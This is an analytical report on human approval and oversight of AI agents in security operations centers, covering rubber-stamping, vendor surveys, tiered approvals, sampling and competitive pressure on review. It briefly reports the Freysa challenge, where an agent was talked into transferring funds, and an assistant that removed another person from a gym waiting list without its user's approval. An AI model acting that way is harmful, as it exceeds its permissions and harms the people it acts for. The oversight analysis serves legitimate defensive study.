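Research on analysts who face mostly false alarms is less clear. *Cry Wolf* (2020) had 51 people each judge 50 simulated login alerts. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The group with fewer false alarms had about 60% higher precision, meaning that more of the alerts they called real were real. But precision falls when real attacks are rarer, even if people judge each alert equally well. The group with fewer false alarms also worked about 39% faster, so the people who saw mostly false alarms weren't just clicking through. The median participant finished in about 16 minutes, which is too short to show how people perform hours into a shift.

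The cost of a careless approval depends on what the reviewer would otherwise be doing. A ten-second click costs about $0.28 at $100 an hour. The figures below use the 8% error rate from the start of this section.

| Who approves | Price of an approval | Errors noticed | Pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst already on duty, ten minutes | $16.67 | 50% | $417 |
| Analyst already on duty, ten seconds | $0.28 | 5% | $69 |
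| Person on duty only for approvals, 20 a day | $83–100 | 50% | $2,100–2,500 |
| Person on duty only for approvals, 20 a day | $83–100 | 5% | $21,000–25,000 |

The ten-second click has the lowest threshold because it costs almost nothing, but it stops only 5% of errors, while a ten-minute review would stop 50%. The objection applies much more strongly to a company that employs night staff only to approve requests, because it pays their full wages however little attention they give each request.

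Rubber-stamping therefore supports removing an approval step only if reviewers would stay careless however few requests they received. If they would pay more attention to fewer requests, it supports making approvals rarer, which is Secure.com's position. Neither Bono nor Banstola and colleagues varied the number of requests per hour, so we can only guess how quickly a SOC reviewer's attention fades and whether it returns when the volume drops.

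A careless approval also affects who takes the blame. Half of ISC2's respondents said their organisation ultimately holds the human decision-maker accountable when an AI-recommended action goes wrong. In Secure.com's example, an agent asks for approval forty times an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each request, so the analyst takes on responsibility for errors they have little chance of finding.

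## How do teams move from approving actions to supervising them?

Most security teams that use AI still want a person to approve what it does. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 70% of respondents said that AI in their SOC can act once a person approves. Another 14% let it act independently, and 13% use it only for recommendations. Darktrace, which sells AI security software, and AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 security staff in 14 countries in October and November 2025.

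Teams that go further often start by letting an agent close the alerts it judges harmless, after a period in which analysts review its verdicts and mostly agree with them. Whether that agreement justifies dropping the approval step depends on how carefully the analysts were checking.

### What the surveys can show

Darktrace's answers vary with the respondent's job.

| Role | AI acts independently | AI acts with approval | AI only recommends |
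|---|---|---|---|
| Security chiefs | 18% | 75% | 5% |
| IT managers | 15% | 71% | 12% |
| Security architects | 9% | 61% | 25% |
| Threat analysts | 9% | 58% | 27% |

Darktrace suspects that chiefs overestimate how advanced their technology is and that practitioners have the more realistic view. That is plausible, but the chiefs and analysts may work for different companies, and a chief may know of automatic actions that an analyst never sees. Also, only about 120 people, 8% of the sample, were operators, analysts or incident responders, so 9% of them is about 11 people. Roughly three quarters of the sample were executives, managers or team leads. If more had been hands-on staff, the share reporting independent action would probably have been below 14%.

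In the same survey, 74% of respondents said they are limiting AI's autonomy until its explanations improve, even though 89% said they already have good visibility into its reasoning. Seeing that reasoning is evidently not enough for many teams to let AI make the decisions.

Darktrace's answer options also refer to AI taking action, and many people wouldn't count closing an alert as an action. A team whose agent closes harmless alerts without review but asks before isolating a server could truthfully choose "with approval". The 14% may therefore leave out many teams that have already stopped requiring approval to close alerts.

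Torq, which sells SOC automation, surveyed more than 450 security leaders in four countries. According to its *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026), 97% were confident that AI can handle triage, but only 35% used it for that. Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) gives a similar gap for containment, with 92% confident and 37% using it. Torq blames tools that don't let teams set limits on autonomy, a problem it claims its own product solves. A simpler explanation is that security chiefs risk nothing by expressing confidence in AI, but can be blamed for what it does if they let it act. Slightly more leaders reported using AI for containment than for triage, which is odd because triage usually comes first. Some may have counted older playbooks that isolate machines automatically.

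Torq also found that 72% were comfortable with full autonomy for incidents of medium severity and below, and that only 3% wanted human approval for everything. These answers describe what leaders would accept, while Darktrace asked what their teams do. Overseeing AI output still takes analysts 8.6 hours a week, according to Torq, or about a fifth of a 40-hour week. At the $100 an hour used earlier and 45 working weeks, that costs about $39,000 a year per analyst.

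Splunk, which sells SIEM software, cites research by the firm Omdia in Mitra's *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*. Mitra reports that 56% of organisations believe they can have a fully autonomous SOC within three years, and 65% already use agentic AI in security operations, but 84% describe their approach as AI-assisted or AI-augmented. Mitra gives no sample size, and the 56% may be too high because people tend to be optimistic when they forecast for their own organisations.

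Other surveys also find that more teams use AI than rely on it:

- BetaNews' *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools* reports that 87% of more than 700 respondents were deploying, piloting or evaluating such tools, and 31% used them across core workflows.
- Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) gives 79% of SOCs using AI tools and 36% with AI built into a defined workflow.
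- Arctic Wolf, a managed security provider, surveyed 1,350 leaders. Cybersecurity Dive reports that blocking malicious addresses and domains was the only activity that a majority let agents perform. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates*, 53% trusted AI with narrow actions of this kind.

This gap is probably real because it appears within each questionnaire, even though sellers paid for most of the research. The exact percentages are less reliable because respondents decide for themselves what "agentic" or "autonomous" means, and Darktrace itself suspects that some misidentified the types of AI they use.

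The surveys also don't show whether approval is disappearing. Darktrace, Torq and Splunk each give figures for a single date. The SANS AI survey discussed earlier comes closest to repeating a question, but it tracks how many teams use AI rather than what they allow it to do. Comparing different surveys over time would be misleading. For example, Kelly reports a Dropzone AI survey, published in November 2026, in which 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations. That figure isn't evidence of a rise from Darktrace's 14% a year earlier, because a team can let an agent investigate by itself and still approve every closure and containment.

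### Elastic's security team in 2026

Elastic says its own SOC went from ignoring its agents' verdicts to letting AI close some cases alone. Maggie Musquez, a senior security automation engineer at Elastic, puts the share of cases that AI closes at 12% in *Articles by Maggie Musquez*. In an earlier post, dated 25 August 2026, she explained how the accuracy of the agents' verdicts rose from 60% to 92%.

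Elastic did not switch models to achieve this. It split the work among three agents and gave them the extra context described earlier:

1. The first agent looks for patterns in the past 30 days of closed cases from the same detection rule. It also receives personnel data, because someone who has just joined the company or is about to leave may pose a higher risk.
2. The second agent follows the instructions that Elastic's engineers wrote for that rule, queries the logs, and gives a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 100%.
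3. The third agent writes the summary. Elastic tells it to write the opening lines for "an analyst who has 5 seconds".

Analysts receive the alert in Slack and can close it from a phone with the one-click button described earlier. An analyst who disagrees with the verdict can flag it as wrong and explain why, but doesn't have to.

Accuracy here again means agreement with the analyst's reason for closing the case. Musquez broke this accuracy down by the agent's stated confidence when deciding whether to let AI close cases alone. That is a sensible check because an agent's stated confidence may be 95% when it is right only 80% of the time. Sorting past cases by confidence shows how often analysts agreed at each level, so the team can set a cut-off above which disagreement is rare. The AI agrees with analysts 92% of the time, so letting it close only 12% of cases and leaving the rest to analysts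 suggests a cautious choice.

But analysts may see a smaller share of alerts than of cases. In the pipeline that Elastic describes in a companion post, a first agent closes some alerts before the rest become cases. Elastic gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 alerts a month, of which this agent might close 5,000. If AI then closed 12% of the remaining 5,000 as cases, no analyst would have reviewed 5,600 of the original alerts, or 56%.

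### The steps from recommendation to automatic closure

Elastic's experience and its advice to customers suggest a general sequence:

1. The agent recommends a verdict, and analysts investigate as before.
2. Analysts begin to rely on the agent's investigation and approve its verdict quickly.
3. The team keeps a record of how often analysts and the agent agree.
4. The software closes one class of alert by itself, usually false positives in which the agent has high confidence.
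5. The team widens the class by adding detection rules or accepting lower confidence, and may later include some containment actions.

Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* recommends that customers start with a few detection rules they understand well and leave automatic closure off, which is the default. The agent adds notes and tags, and the analysts who normally handle those alerts check them. Once the results are reliable, the customer turns on automatic closure for one rule at a time. Elastic also gives customers the good advice to watch for missed attacks more closely than they track the size of the queue, although missed attacks are hard to detect.

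The next version of the product went further by letting some actions take effect before analysts review them. *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a preview of agents with three modes: Manual, Assisted and Supervised. In Supervised mode, analysts are on the loop, reviewing selected actions only afterwards. Elastic still promises that nothing changes in a customer's systems without the customer's approval, which can be true if choosing the mode counts as approval. In that case, the customer approves a whole class of future actions at once, without seeing the evidence for any of them.

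Many alerts skip the first three steps because nobody was reviewing them. Kelly reports that, in Dropzone's survey, 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. Abstract, another security vendor, makes a similar point about its own product. Help Net Security's *Abstract links automated response actions directly to SIEM detection rules* (2026) describes alerts that used to expire or that analysts closed in bulk to keep the queue moving. If an agent investigates those alerts and closes them on its own, the team loses no human check and may catch attacks it would otherwise have missed. This argument doesn't apply to alerts that analysts were examining properly.

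### What a record of agreement proves

The third step is the weakest. Hurried approvals make the agent appear more accurate than it is, so the team may conclude that approval was unnecessary. If p is again the agent's error rate, q is the share of errors that reviewers notice, and they never reject a correct decision, then

recorded error rate = p × q

Suppose 8% of an agent's closures are wrong and hurried analysts notice 5% of those errors. The recorded error rate will be 0.4%, and the agreement rate will be 99.6%. At $5 a check, a reviewer who notices half of the errors is worth paying for if a wrong closure costs more than $125 on average. A manager who mistook 0.4% for the true error rate would put that threshold at $2,500, and could wrongly conclude that careful review isn't worth paying for.

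Even analysts who are trying to get the answer right may agree more often because they have seen the agent's verdict. Bono's phishing trial, discussed earlier, allows an estimate of the size of this effect. If 95% of an agent's "harmless" verdicts are right, then at the rates in his trial, analysts working alone would reach the same verdict about 63% of the time, and analysts who saw the agent's verdict would agree about 84% of the time. Agreement would rise by 21 percentage points without any improvement in the agent.

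This may account for part of Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%. When the figure was 60%, the analysts were ignoring the summaries, so their verdicts were largely independent. By 92%, they were reading the agent's conclusion before giving their own, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The agents probably did improve a great deal, since they had gained instructions and local knowledge, but we can't tell how much of the 32-point rise came from better verdicts.

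The agents also learn from the analysts they are compared with. Elastic tells the first agent to treat the analysts' past closure reasons as "the truth". If analysts have been wrongly closing a certain kind of alert for a month, the agent will learn to do the same, and the agreement score will go up. Each hurried approval also becomes part of the history the agent consults for the next alert.

Elastic's record still has some value. After the changes that raised accuracy, the analysts disagreed with about one verdict in 12, so they weren't approving everything. Elastic added the one-click button later, so the button probably doesn't explain the rise. Many of the disagreements may also have been false alarms by the agent. Elastic's example of an error is an agent calling harmless activity suspicious, and in the university SOC described earlier, 34 of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed became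 less serious. If Elastic's disagreements are similar, its "harmless" verdicts, which are the ones that matter for automatic closure, are more reliable than the overall 92% suggests.

A team would need a lot of evidence to rule out rare, expensive errors. To be 95% confident that fewer than one closure in 1,000 is wrong, it would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen closures and find no mistakes. Analysts would have to judge each alert before seeing the agent's verdict. At 30 minutes each, the checks would take 1,500 hours, more than a full year of one analyst's productive time, and cost $150,000. One-click approvals cost far less but give the team far less information.

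Teams will usually first automate the class of alerts on which analysts and the agent agree most often. Agreement can be high because the alerts are easy to judge or because analysts have stopped checking them, and the record alone doesn't show which. Once the agent closes these alerts by itself, the team no longer collects the analyst verdicts that could reveal a mistake. If the system stores the agent's closures with those of analysts without marking which is which, the agent may also treat its own past decisions as correct.

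### A security chief who keeps the decision

In *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*, the security chief of a Fortune 500 company told Asplund about a more cautious approach. The company built its own agents on top of its existing tools and OpenAI's models. At Tier 1, the agents identify duplicate alerts and false positives by comparing new alerts with past ones. Analysts make the final decision on every recommended action and every closure. Most sellers that promise human approval don't require it for closures.

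The chief plans to keep this arrangement until the company has "more historical data and confidence in the system". The company logs the agents' work so that staff can review it. The chief mainly feared wrong decisions, including false alarms and missed attacks, and worried less about data leaks and downtime because the agents operate within a restricted environment.

But the chief also described the company's position as temporary, and said that in the next 12 months an agent might close false positives and duplicates without a person. The company is therefore at an earlier step of the same sequence as Elastic and intends to start with the same class of decisions. Closing duplicates is relatively safe if someone examines the original alert, but closing false positives is riskier.

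A year of records could show fairly well which kinds of closure are safe if the analysts investigate each alert properly before deciding. If they mostly accept the agent's recommendation, a longer record will give the company little more reason for confidence.

### Announced and shipped autonomy

Companies tend to announce more autonomy than they ship. Elastic advertises "closed-loop containment", in which agents respond to an attack from start to finish. But the features it describes in more detail are a setting that closes false positives, which is off by default, and the preview with a Supervised mode.

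According to Help Net Security, Abstract's product starts containment actions automatically as soon as a detection rule matches. But the customer attaches the action to the rule in advance, much as security teams have long done with playbooks, so triggering it doesn't require an agent's judgement about the particular case. Containment without human approval is therefore not necessarily evidence that a team trusts an agent.

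Exabeam, another security vendor, calls its latest release an agentic SOC. Help Net Security's *Exabeam brings AI-assisted security investigations to data that must stay on-premises* (2026) describes agents that investigate cases autonomously while people keep control of judgement and response. Exabeam says its agent triages an average case in about ten minutes, compared with five hours for a person. That manual figure is ten times the half-hour that Elastic and D3 Security allow for an investigation. Exabeam counts cases, which may combine several alerts, but the comparison still makes a person look unusually slow.

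Customers' statements can be just as hard to interpret. Torq quotes the security chief of Carvana, an online car dealer, who says Torq's agents now handle all of its Tier 1 alerts. That could mean the agents investigate each alert and pass it to an analyst, or that they close most alerts without one. Arctic Wolf says its system resolves investigations in seconds and also validates every decision through its software and "human oversight". A person can't properly review an investigation in a few seconds, so either someone checks the work later or "oversight" means something less than reviewing each decision.

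### Where staffing was the stated reason

Companies cite staffing mainly to explain why they want agents, but they more often cite accuracy and trust to explain how much autonomy to allow.

| Who | What AI does without approval | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic, companion post | Closes alerts and cases it is confident are harmless | Hiring can't keep up with alert volume, and attacks are faster |
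| Elastic, August 2026 post | None described, as analysts close the cases | More accurate verdicts and less analyst time wasted |
| Splunk | No specific action | Threats grow faster than teams, which can't hire enough people |
| Exabeam | Investigates cases | Faster threats, and results "without adding headcount" |
| Abstract | Runs containment that the customer attached to a rule | Speed of attacks |
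| Fortune 500 company | None, though it is considering closures | Keeps approval for fear of wrong decisions |

PayPal and Vodafone fit the same pattern, since PayPal's chief cited certainty about particular threats and Vodafone's chief cited scale. In Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), 95% of 500 security professionals said AI helps with staffing shortages. That supports using AI to investigate alerts, but it doesn't show that any respondent dropped an approval because they were short of staff. Arctic Wolf's respondents said they distrust agents because agents lack human intuition, sometimes make mistakes and pose privacy risks when their access to data is unmonitored.

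Elastic's companion post is the clearest example of a staff shortage and the end of human approval appearing together. Elastic argues that hiring doesn't scale, then describes software that closes alerts no analyst has seen. Elastic built the system because of the shortage, but the software closes alerts without approval only when its confidence is high.

Companies cite cost less often than staffing. Elastic discusses the cost of running its agents at length, but gives no figure for the wages that one-click approval saves. Companies' published reasons may also differ from their private ones. Few companies would want to tell customers that they stopped reviewing alerts to save money, and a vendor has an incentive to say that its agents became accurate enough.

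## What can a short-staffed team do other than drop approvals?

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day and its analysts have six hours to review an agent's work. Spending three minutes on each verdict would take 50 hours, so most of the agent's decisions will go unreviewed, but the team can choose which ones. It can shrink the queue with fixed rules, keep approval for the most damaging actions, and check a random sample of closed alerts. To cover the hours when nobody is on duty, it can set containment actions to expire unless someone confirms them, or share reviewers with other organisations.

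### Fixed rules for predictable alerts

The simplest way to save review time is to close predictable false alarms before an agent or a person sees them, as Elastic does with its fixed queries. Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe heavier filtering at Expel, a managed security provider. They illustrate the company's actual process with made-up numbers for a typical day. A program called Josie processes millions of events and passes about 500 alerts to analysts, who investigate 33 in depth and find two or three incidents.

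Fixed rules help most where analysts keep making the same decision for the same reason. At the university, for example, 15 harmless alerts were about a kind of service that students regularly use. A rule could close these alerts when they come from the student network and still send those about university servers to an analyst.

Closing routine alerts with fixed rules can save a lot of time. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, the detection rule for mail-server logins produced 34.7% of the alerts, none of them part of the attack. If fixed rules closed the same share of 1,000 alerts a day, the team would check 347 fewer verdicts and save about 17 hours. But a rule that closed the alert for every successful login would also do so when an attacker logged in with a stolen password. A safer rule would also require a familiar device and a usual location, and would close fewer alerts.

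A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and the team can test it on last year's alerts before switching it on. But nobody looks at the alerts it closes. Its conditions also go out of date, for example when the company gives up a range of internet addresses that the rule still treats as the company's. An expiry date on each rule would prompt someone to review it.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, which may carry less risk than handing the work to agents. For a SOC, that could mean rewriting a detection rule that has produced only false alarms for a year.

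### Approval for the riskiest actions

Tiered approval sorts actions by how easily the team can undo them and how much damage they could do. UnderDefense uses three tiers: the agent reads data on its own, makes reversible changes and notifies analysts, and waits for a person to approve irreversible actions. If the team is unsure about an action, UnderDefense advises putting it in the higher tier. In *Approval Fatigue Is Quietly Breaking Your AI SOC*, Secure.com adds a group of actions, such as mass deletion, that the agent may never take, so a tired reviewer can't approve one by mistake.

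Sellers put the same action in different tiers:

| Action | How to undo a mistake | ReliaQuest | UnderDefense | Strike48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs for context | Nothing to undo | Mostly without approval | Agent acts alone | Agent acts alone |
| Block a malicious address at the firewall | Remove the block | Agent acts, analyst reviews later | Agent acts and notifies analysts | Approval |
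| Disable an employee's account | Switch it back on | Agent acts, except perhaps for executives | Approval | Approval |
| Isolate a computer | Reconnect it | Approval if the system is critical | Approval | Approval |
| Wipe a computer | Lost evidence is gone | Approval | Approval | Approval |

A team could let the agent in the earlier worked example take 15 of its 20 daily containment actions without approval. Approvals would then take 50 minutes a day instead of 200, saving about $91,000 of the $122,000 they cost each year. If one in 100 of the unapproved actions is wrong, that is about 55 mistakes a year, and a reviewer who catches half would have stopped about 27 of them. The change saves money overall if those 27 mistakes cost less than about $3,300 each on average.

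A threshold based on financial loss is a better guide to which actions need approval than reversibility alone. Anyone can reconnect a wrongly isolated order server in a minute, but if the shop loses $1,000 an hour and notices after four hours, the mistake costs $4,000. UnderDefense calls isolation and account suspension irreversible, but software can easily undo both, so the label makes sense only if it refers to their consequences.

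Even a quick reversal may come only just in time. UnderDefense's page describes a network access control that nearly caused a disaster on a Hong Kong trading floor, where staff could roll it back in fractions of a second. An action may also have no undo step. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list without its user's approval and couldn't reverse the change. That was a booking system, but a SOC should likewise test the undo step before it lets an agent act alone.

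Whoever sets the tiers also needs to know the organisation. ReliaQuest gives the example of an online storage folder left open to the public. Closing it is normally safe, but doing so takes down any live service that is reading files from it. A seller's standard list can't contain that detail, so ReliaQuest is right to tell buyers to ask, "Who set the mapping?" The Five Eyes agencies recommend that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. But the seller may be the designer, so a customer could follow this advice and still accept the seller's tiers without reading them.

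A team could also limit how many actions an agent takes without approval, because actions that do little harm individually can add up. Blocking 500 addresses, for example, could cut off customers. The team could let an agent isolate up to five laptops an hour and require approval after that. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, includes rate limits of this kind among its controls.

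The team needs to enforce the tiers in software, because a model may ignore written instructions, either on its own or because an attacker manipulates it. UnderDefense cites the Freysa challenge, in which an AI agent transferred about $47,000 after 482 failed attempts to persuade it. An agent without permission to transfer funds couldn't have done so, whatever messages it received.

### Actions that expire

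Even with tiers, someone has to answer the remaining requests at 3 a.m. Instead, the agent could isolate a laptop immediately and release it at a set time unless a day-shift analyst extends the isolation. The company would then avoid most of the cost of round-the-clock staffing.

Security products already let teams limit containment actions and undo them. According to documentation from Swimlane, a security automation vendor, a user who starts a Darktrace containment action by hand specifies the device, action type, duration and reason. Cisco offers a ready-made step that clears an earlier Darktrace action. Darktrace also lets customers limit automatic response to certain hours, devices or events, so a firm could allow it only while its SOC is closed.

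A wrong action harms the business until someone reviews it. A wrongly isolated laptop does little harm overnight, but isolating the shop's order server from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. would cost $15,000. Letting an action expire also can't restore a wiped disk.

When the attack is real, the attacker can regain access to the machine once the isolation expires. A 12-hour isolation that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends at 6 a.m. on Saturday, two days before anyone returns to the office. It would need to last 63 hours to reach 9 a.m. on Monday.

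IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default when supervisors are unreachable. That is sensible for an agent that makes payments, because denial only delays the payment. In a SOC, denying an overnight request to isolate a machine leaves a suspected attacker with access until morning. Isolating the machine for a limited time is often the safer default there, at least for laptops.

Darktrace claims that many organisations start by confirming each action and switch to full autonomy "within weeks". At 20 actions a day, three weeks would give a team 420 decisions, and about four would be wrong if the error rate were one in 100. Four mistakes are too few to show which kinds of action are risky, so expiry times would still be useful after the switch.

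Approvals can also expire. IMDA describes a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent that needs new permission to edit files in each session. The agent can also require new approval when a command resembles one the developer has already allowed but contains something suspicious. A SOC analyst could similarly allow one type of block for a single shift instead of permanently.

### Checking a random sample

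Sampling suits closed alerts because wrong closures rarely come to light by themselves. If analysts recognise every error they look at, the chance that a random sample contains at least one is

chance = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a team has 1,000 automatic closures a day, 1% of them are wrong, and an analyst checks 50, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The analyst therefore has about a 39% chance of finding at least one error in a day, and a 92% chance over five days.

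Over those five days the agent wrongly closes 50 alerts, of which the sample contains only two or three. Sampling can therefore measure the error rate, but it misses most individual errors. After 20 days and 1,000 checks, the team would expect to have found about ten errors, which would put the true rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%.

Rare errors take much longer to find. The last row below uses the error rate calculated earlier for the best common agent design, assuming one alert in 1,000 is an attack.

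| Closures that are wrong | Wrong closures a day | Chance of finding one in a day | Chance over five days | Average time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 39% | 92% | 2 days |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5% | 22% | 20 days |
| 0.04% | 0.4 | 2% | 10% | 50 days |

A week in which analysts find no errors is weak evidence that an agent is safe, but finding one error can lead them to many others. If the agent misread one kind of alert, analysts can reopen every similar alert it closed that month.

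Reviewers also miss errors. At the rates in Bono's phishing trial, the 39% daily chance falls to 24% if reviewers see the agent's verdict and to 34% if they don't. Hiding the verdict until analysts have made their own decision should help them catch more errors with little extra work. The agent still chooses the evidence they see, though, and may have searched for the wrong thing. Having analysts investigate a few cases from scratch would help reveal such mistakes.

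Wirespeed, a security vendor, borrows a procedure from factories, where inspectors accept or reject a whole batch after checking a sample. In its example, an analyst checks 20 alerts chosen at random from a batch of 100 and accepts the batch only if there are no critical errors in the sample. A batch containing one missed attack would still pass four times in five, because the analyst leaves 80 alerts unchecked.

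The six hours available at the start of this section are enough for a useful mix:

- five containment approvals take 50 minutes
- 50 sampled checks take two and a half hours
- five full investigations take another two and a half hours.

That takes about 1.6 full-time analysts over a year, compared with 13.5 to check every verdict. The team gives up the chance to catch most wrong closures and still has nobody on duty at night.

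### Shared reviewers

In Darktrace's survey, 85% of respondents preferred to get new SOC capabilities as a managed service. The question covered SOC capabilities in general, so the result doesn't show that they would let an outsider approve an agent's actions. But outside review clearly appeals to a small firm, which can have a reviewer at 3 a.m. for a fraction of the cost of staffing a seat around the clock.

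One reviewer can serve ten customers only if their requests arrive at different times. If attackers exploit a flaw in widely used software, all ten might need help in the same hour. If each customer sent five requests that took ten minutes apiece, the reviewer would have more than eight hours of work. A customer should ask how many people the provider can call in when this happens.

Shared reviewers may also know little about the customer. They might not know that students use a particular service, that a storage folder supports a live website, or that an administrator is on holiday abroad. Without the university analysts' local knowledge, they would probably accept more of the agent's false alarms and approve more unnecessary containment.

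The customer can reduce this problem by giving the provider a list of important systems and accounts. The provider's reviewer then decides ordinary cases and calls someone at the customer before touching anything on the list. That person can be on call at home, which costs much less than an overnight shift in a SOC, although waking them takes time.

Customers also can't easily tell whether the provider's reviewers are examining the agent's actions. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change those actions and how long they take, since very quick approvals may be a sign of rubber-stamping. A customer could ask for a contract that requires the provider to report both figures. A low rejection rate proves little by itself, but a provider would struggle to justify approvals that consistently take two seconds.

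### Official guidance on approval

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) is the official guidance closest to a SOC's daily work. It recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Blocking an address at a firewall fits both descriptions, because it changes the system but is narrow and easy to undo. The guidance therefore doesn't settle whether Strike48 or ReliaQuest is right about which actions need approval. "Preapproved" suggests that a person may approve a type of action in advance, as SOCs do with playbooks.

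The agency lists oversight fatigue and the pressures of scale, availability and cost among the risks of using AI. The agency accepts automated triage and running several playbooks at once when a team is overloaded, but it still wants people to oversee high-impact decisions.

The joint guidance from the Five Eyes agencies is stricter. It limits agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which, read literally, would rule out an agent that isolates servers even with approval. Yet the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also set out how approval should work for high-impact actions. They recommend:

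- classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility
- holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it
- expanding autonomy in stages and withdrawing it after failures.

The rule on logs matters particularly in a SOC, because an attacker who took over an agent could use it to erase the evidence.

IMDA is the most open about limited staff, acknowledging that continuous oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. Users could add their own limits. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and organisations should train reviewers and audit their work regularly.

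None of these three documents lists closing an alert among the decisions that need approval. In the Australian agency's example of a SOC, analysts review the incidents that the software prioritises, and over time the organisation grows more confident that the software can suppress false alarms. The example doesn't include a check on the suppressed alerts. Elsewhere the agency tells buyers to ask vendors for operational evidence, such as rates of missed attacks. A customer could gather some of that evidence by checking a random sample of suppressed alerts.

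## Does competition wear human oversight down?

Even a sensible mix of fixed rules, approvals and sampled checks costs money. A rival that skips the checks can charge less, and if customers choose the lower price, a team that keeps them must cut back or lose business. Writers on the long-term risks of AI have described this pressure across the economy. Security operations are a good place to look for it because vendors there already compete on price per alert.

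### The theory

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In their view, all three serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and partly because they need human work to run. As AI takes over that work, deliberate steering becomes more important for keeping them serving human interests.

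Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken human oversight. Companies that keep strict oversight would fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". AI also doesn't tire, and a company can copy it for the price of the computing power. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that don't apply to AI.

Security operations centers (SOCs) have already lost some human oversight. When an analyst investigates an alert by hand, the investigation is a human check. When an AI agent investigates instead, approval may be the only step where a person looks at the evidence.

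Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, tells a similar hypothetical story. People check an AI's output carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct it, they drop the checks "in the name of efficiency", and later they give the AI broader and vaguer tasks. Competitors overtake the companies that don't do the same.

He explains this by natural selection, which needs variation, retention (each generation resembles the last) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others). Hendrycks applies these conditions to AI systems, but they can also describe ways of running a SOC:

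- **Variation:** sellers let agents do different things. ReliaQuest's agents may block a malicious address without approval, while Strike48's may not.
- **Retention:** a company usually keeps last year's settings, and a seller can copy a rival's successful feature.
- **Differential fitness:** providers that review less win more customers, or earn more from each one.

Sellers clearly differ, and their settings probably persist. Whether light reviewers win more business is much less certain, and the theory depends on it.

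*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes strong pressures to reduce human oversight despite the harm, but its section on evolution draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper and so adds little independent support for his argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Security operations would face the pressure even if progress stalled, because an agent's investigation already costs far less than a person's. Progress matters more for the consequences, since dropping a review does less harm if the agent has improved.

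### Why customers can't see a careful review

A provider knows what its reviewers cost but not how many breaches they prevent, because a breach that never happened leaves no record. The customer knows even less, since it sees the price and perhaps a promise of human oversight, but not how long anyone spent on each verdict. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning buyers can't judge its quality even after using it.

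Suppose two providers run the same agent for customers with 1,000 alerts a day. One charges $0.97 an alert with no human review, while the other charges $5.97 and has a person spend three minutes checking each verdict. One alert in 1,000 is part of an attack, and the agent wrongly closes 40% of those, the same rate as the best common design in the test by Tsegai and colleagues. Reviewers notice half of the errors, and one wrong closure in 100 leads to a breach costing $4.4 million.

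| | Agent only | Agent and review |
|---|---|---|
| Price a year | $354,000 | $2.18 million |
| Wrong closures a year | 147 | 74 |
| Average number of breaches a year | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Average losses from breaches | $6.5 million | $3.2 million |
| Price plus losses | $6.8 million | $5.4 million |
| Chance of a year without a breach | 23% | 48% |

The careful provider is better value by about $1.4 million a year. But in any one year, almost a quarter of the other provider's customers would have no breach, while about half of the careful provider's customers would have at least one. A buyer who compared one year's results would often draw the wrong conclusion, and would also see that the careful provider charges six times as much.

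These breach rates are surely too high, because few companies lose millions every year. At lower rates, most customers of either provider would have no breaches on record, so the providers would be even harder to tell apart. Review would also be worth less. If only one wrong closure in 200 led to a breach, the checks would prevent about $1.6 million of losses and cost $1.8 million. Neither the buyer nor the provider knows which rate is right, so the buyer will probably choose on price.

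A managed security provider's customer bears most of the loss from a breach, unless the contract shifts some of it to the provider. A company that runs its own SOC both pays for the review and suffers the breach, so it has more reason to spend the right amount. If competition weakens human review anywhere, it is most likely to do so at managed security providers.

### Signs of cost pressure

Gartner (2026), in its February list of cybersecurity trends, attributes the rise of AI-enabled SOCs to cost optimisation and growing interest in AI. That supports the claim that cost drives companies to adopt agents, but it doesn't show that cost leads them to remove approval. In the same passage, Gartner recommends building human-in-the-loop frameworks into the new processes. Gartner also expects AI to add to staffing pressure and bring new costs for tools and training, so the savings may be smaller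 than buyers hope.

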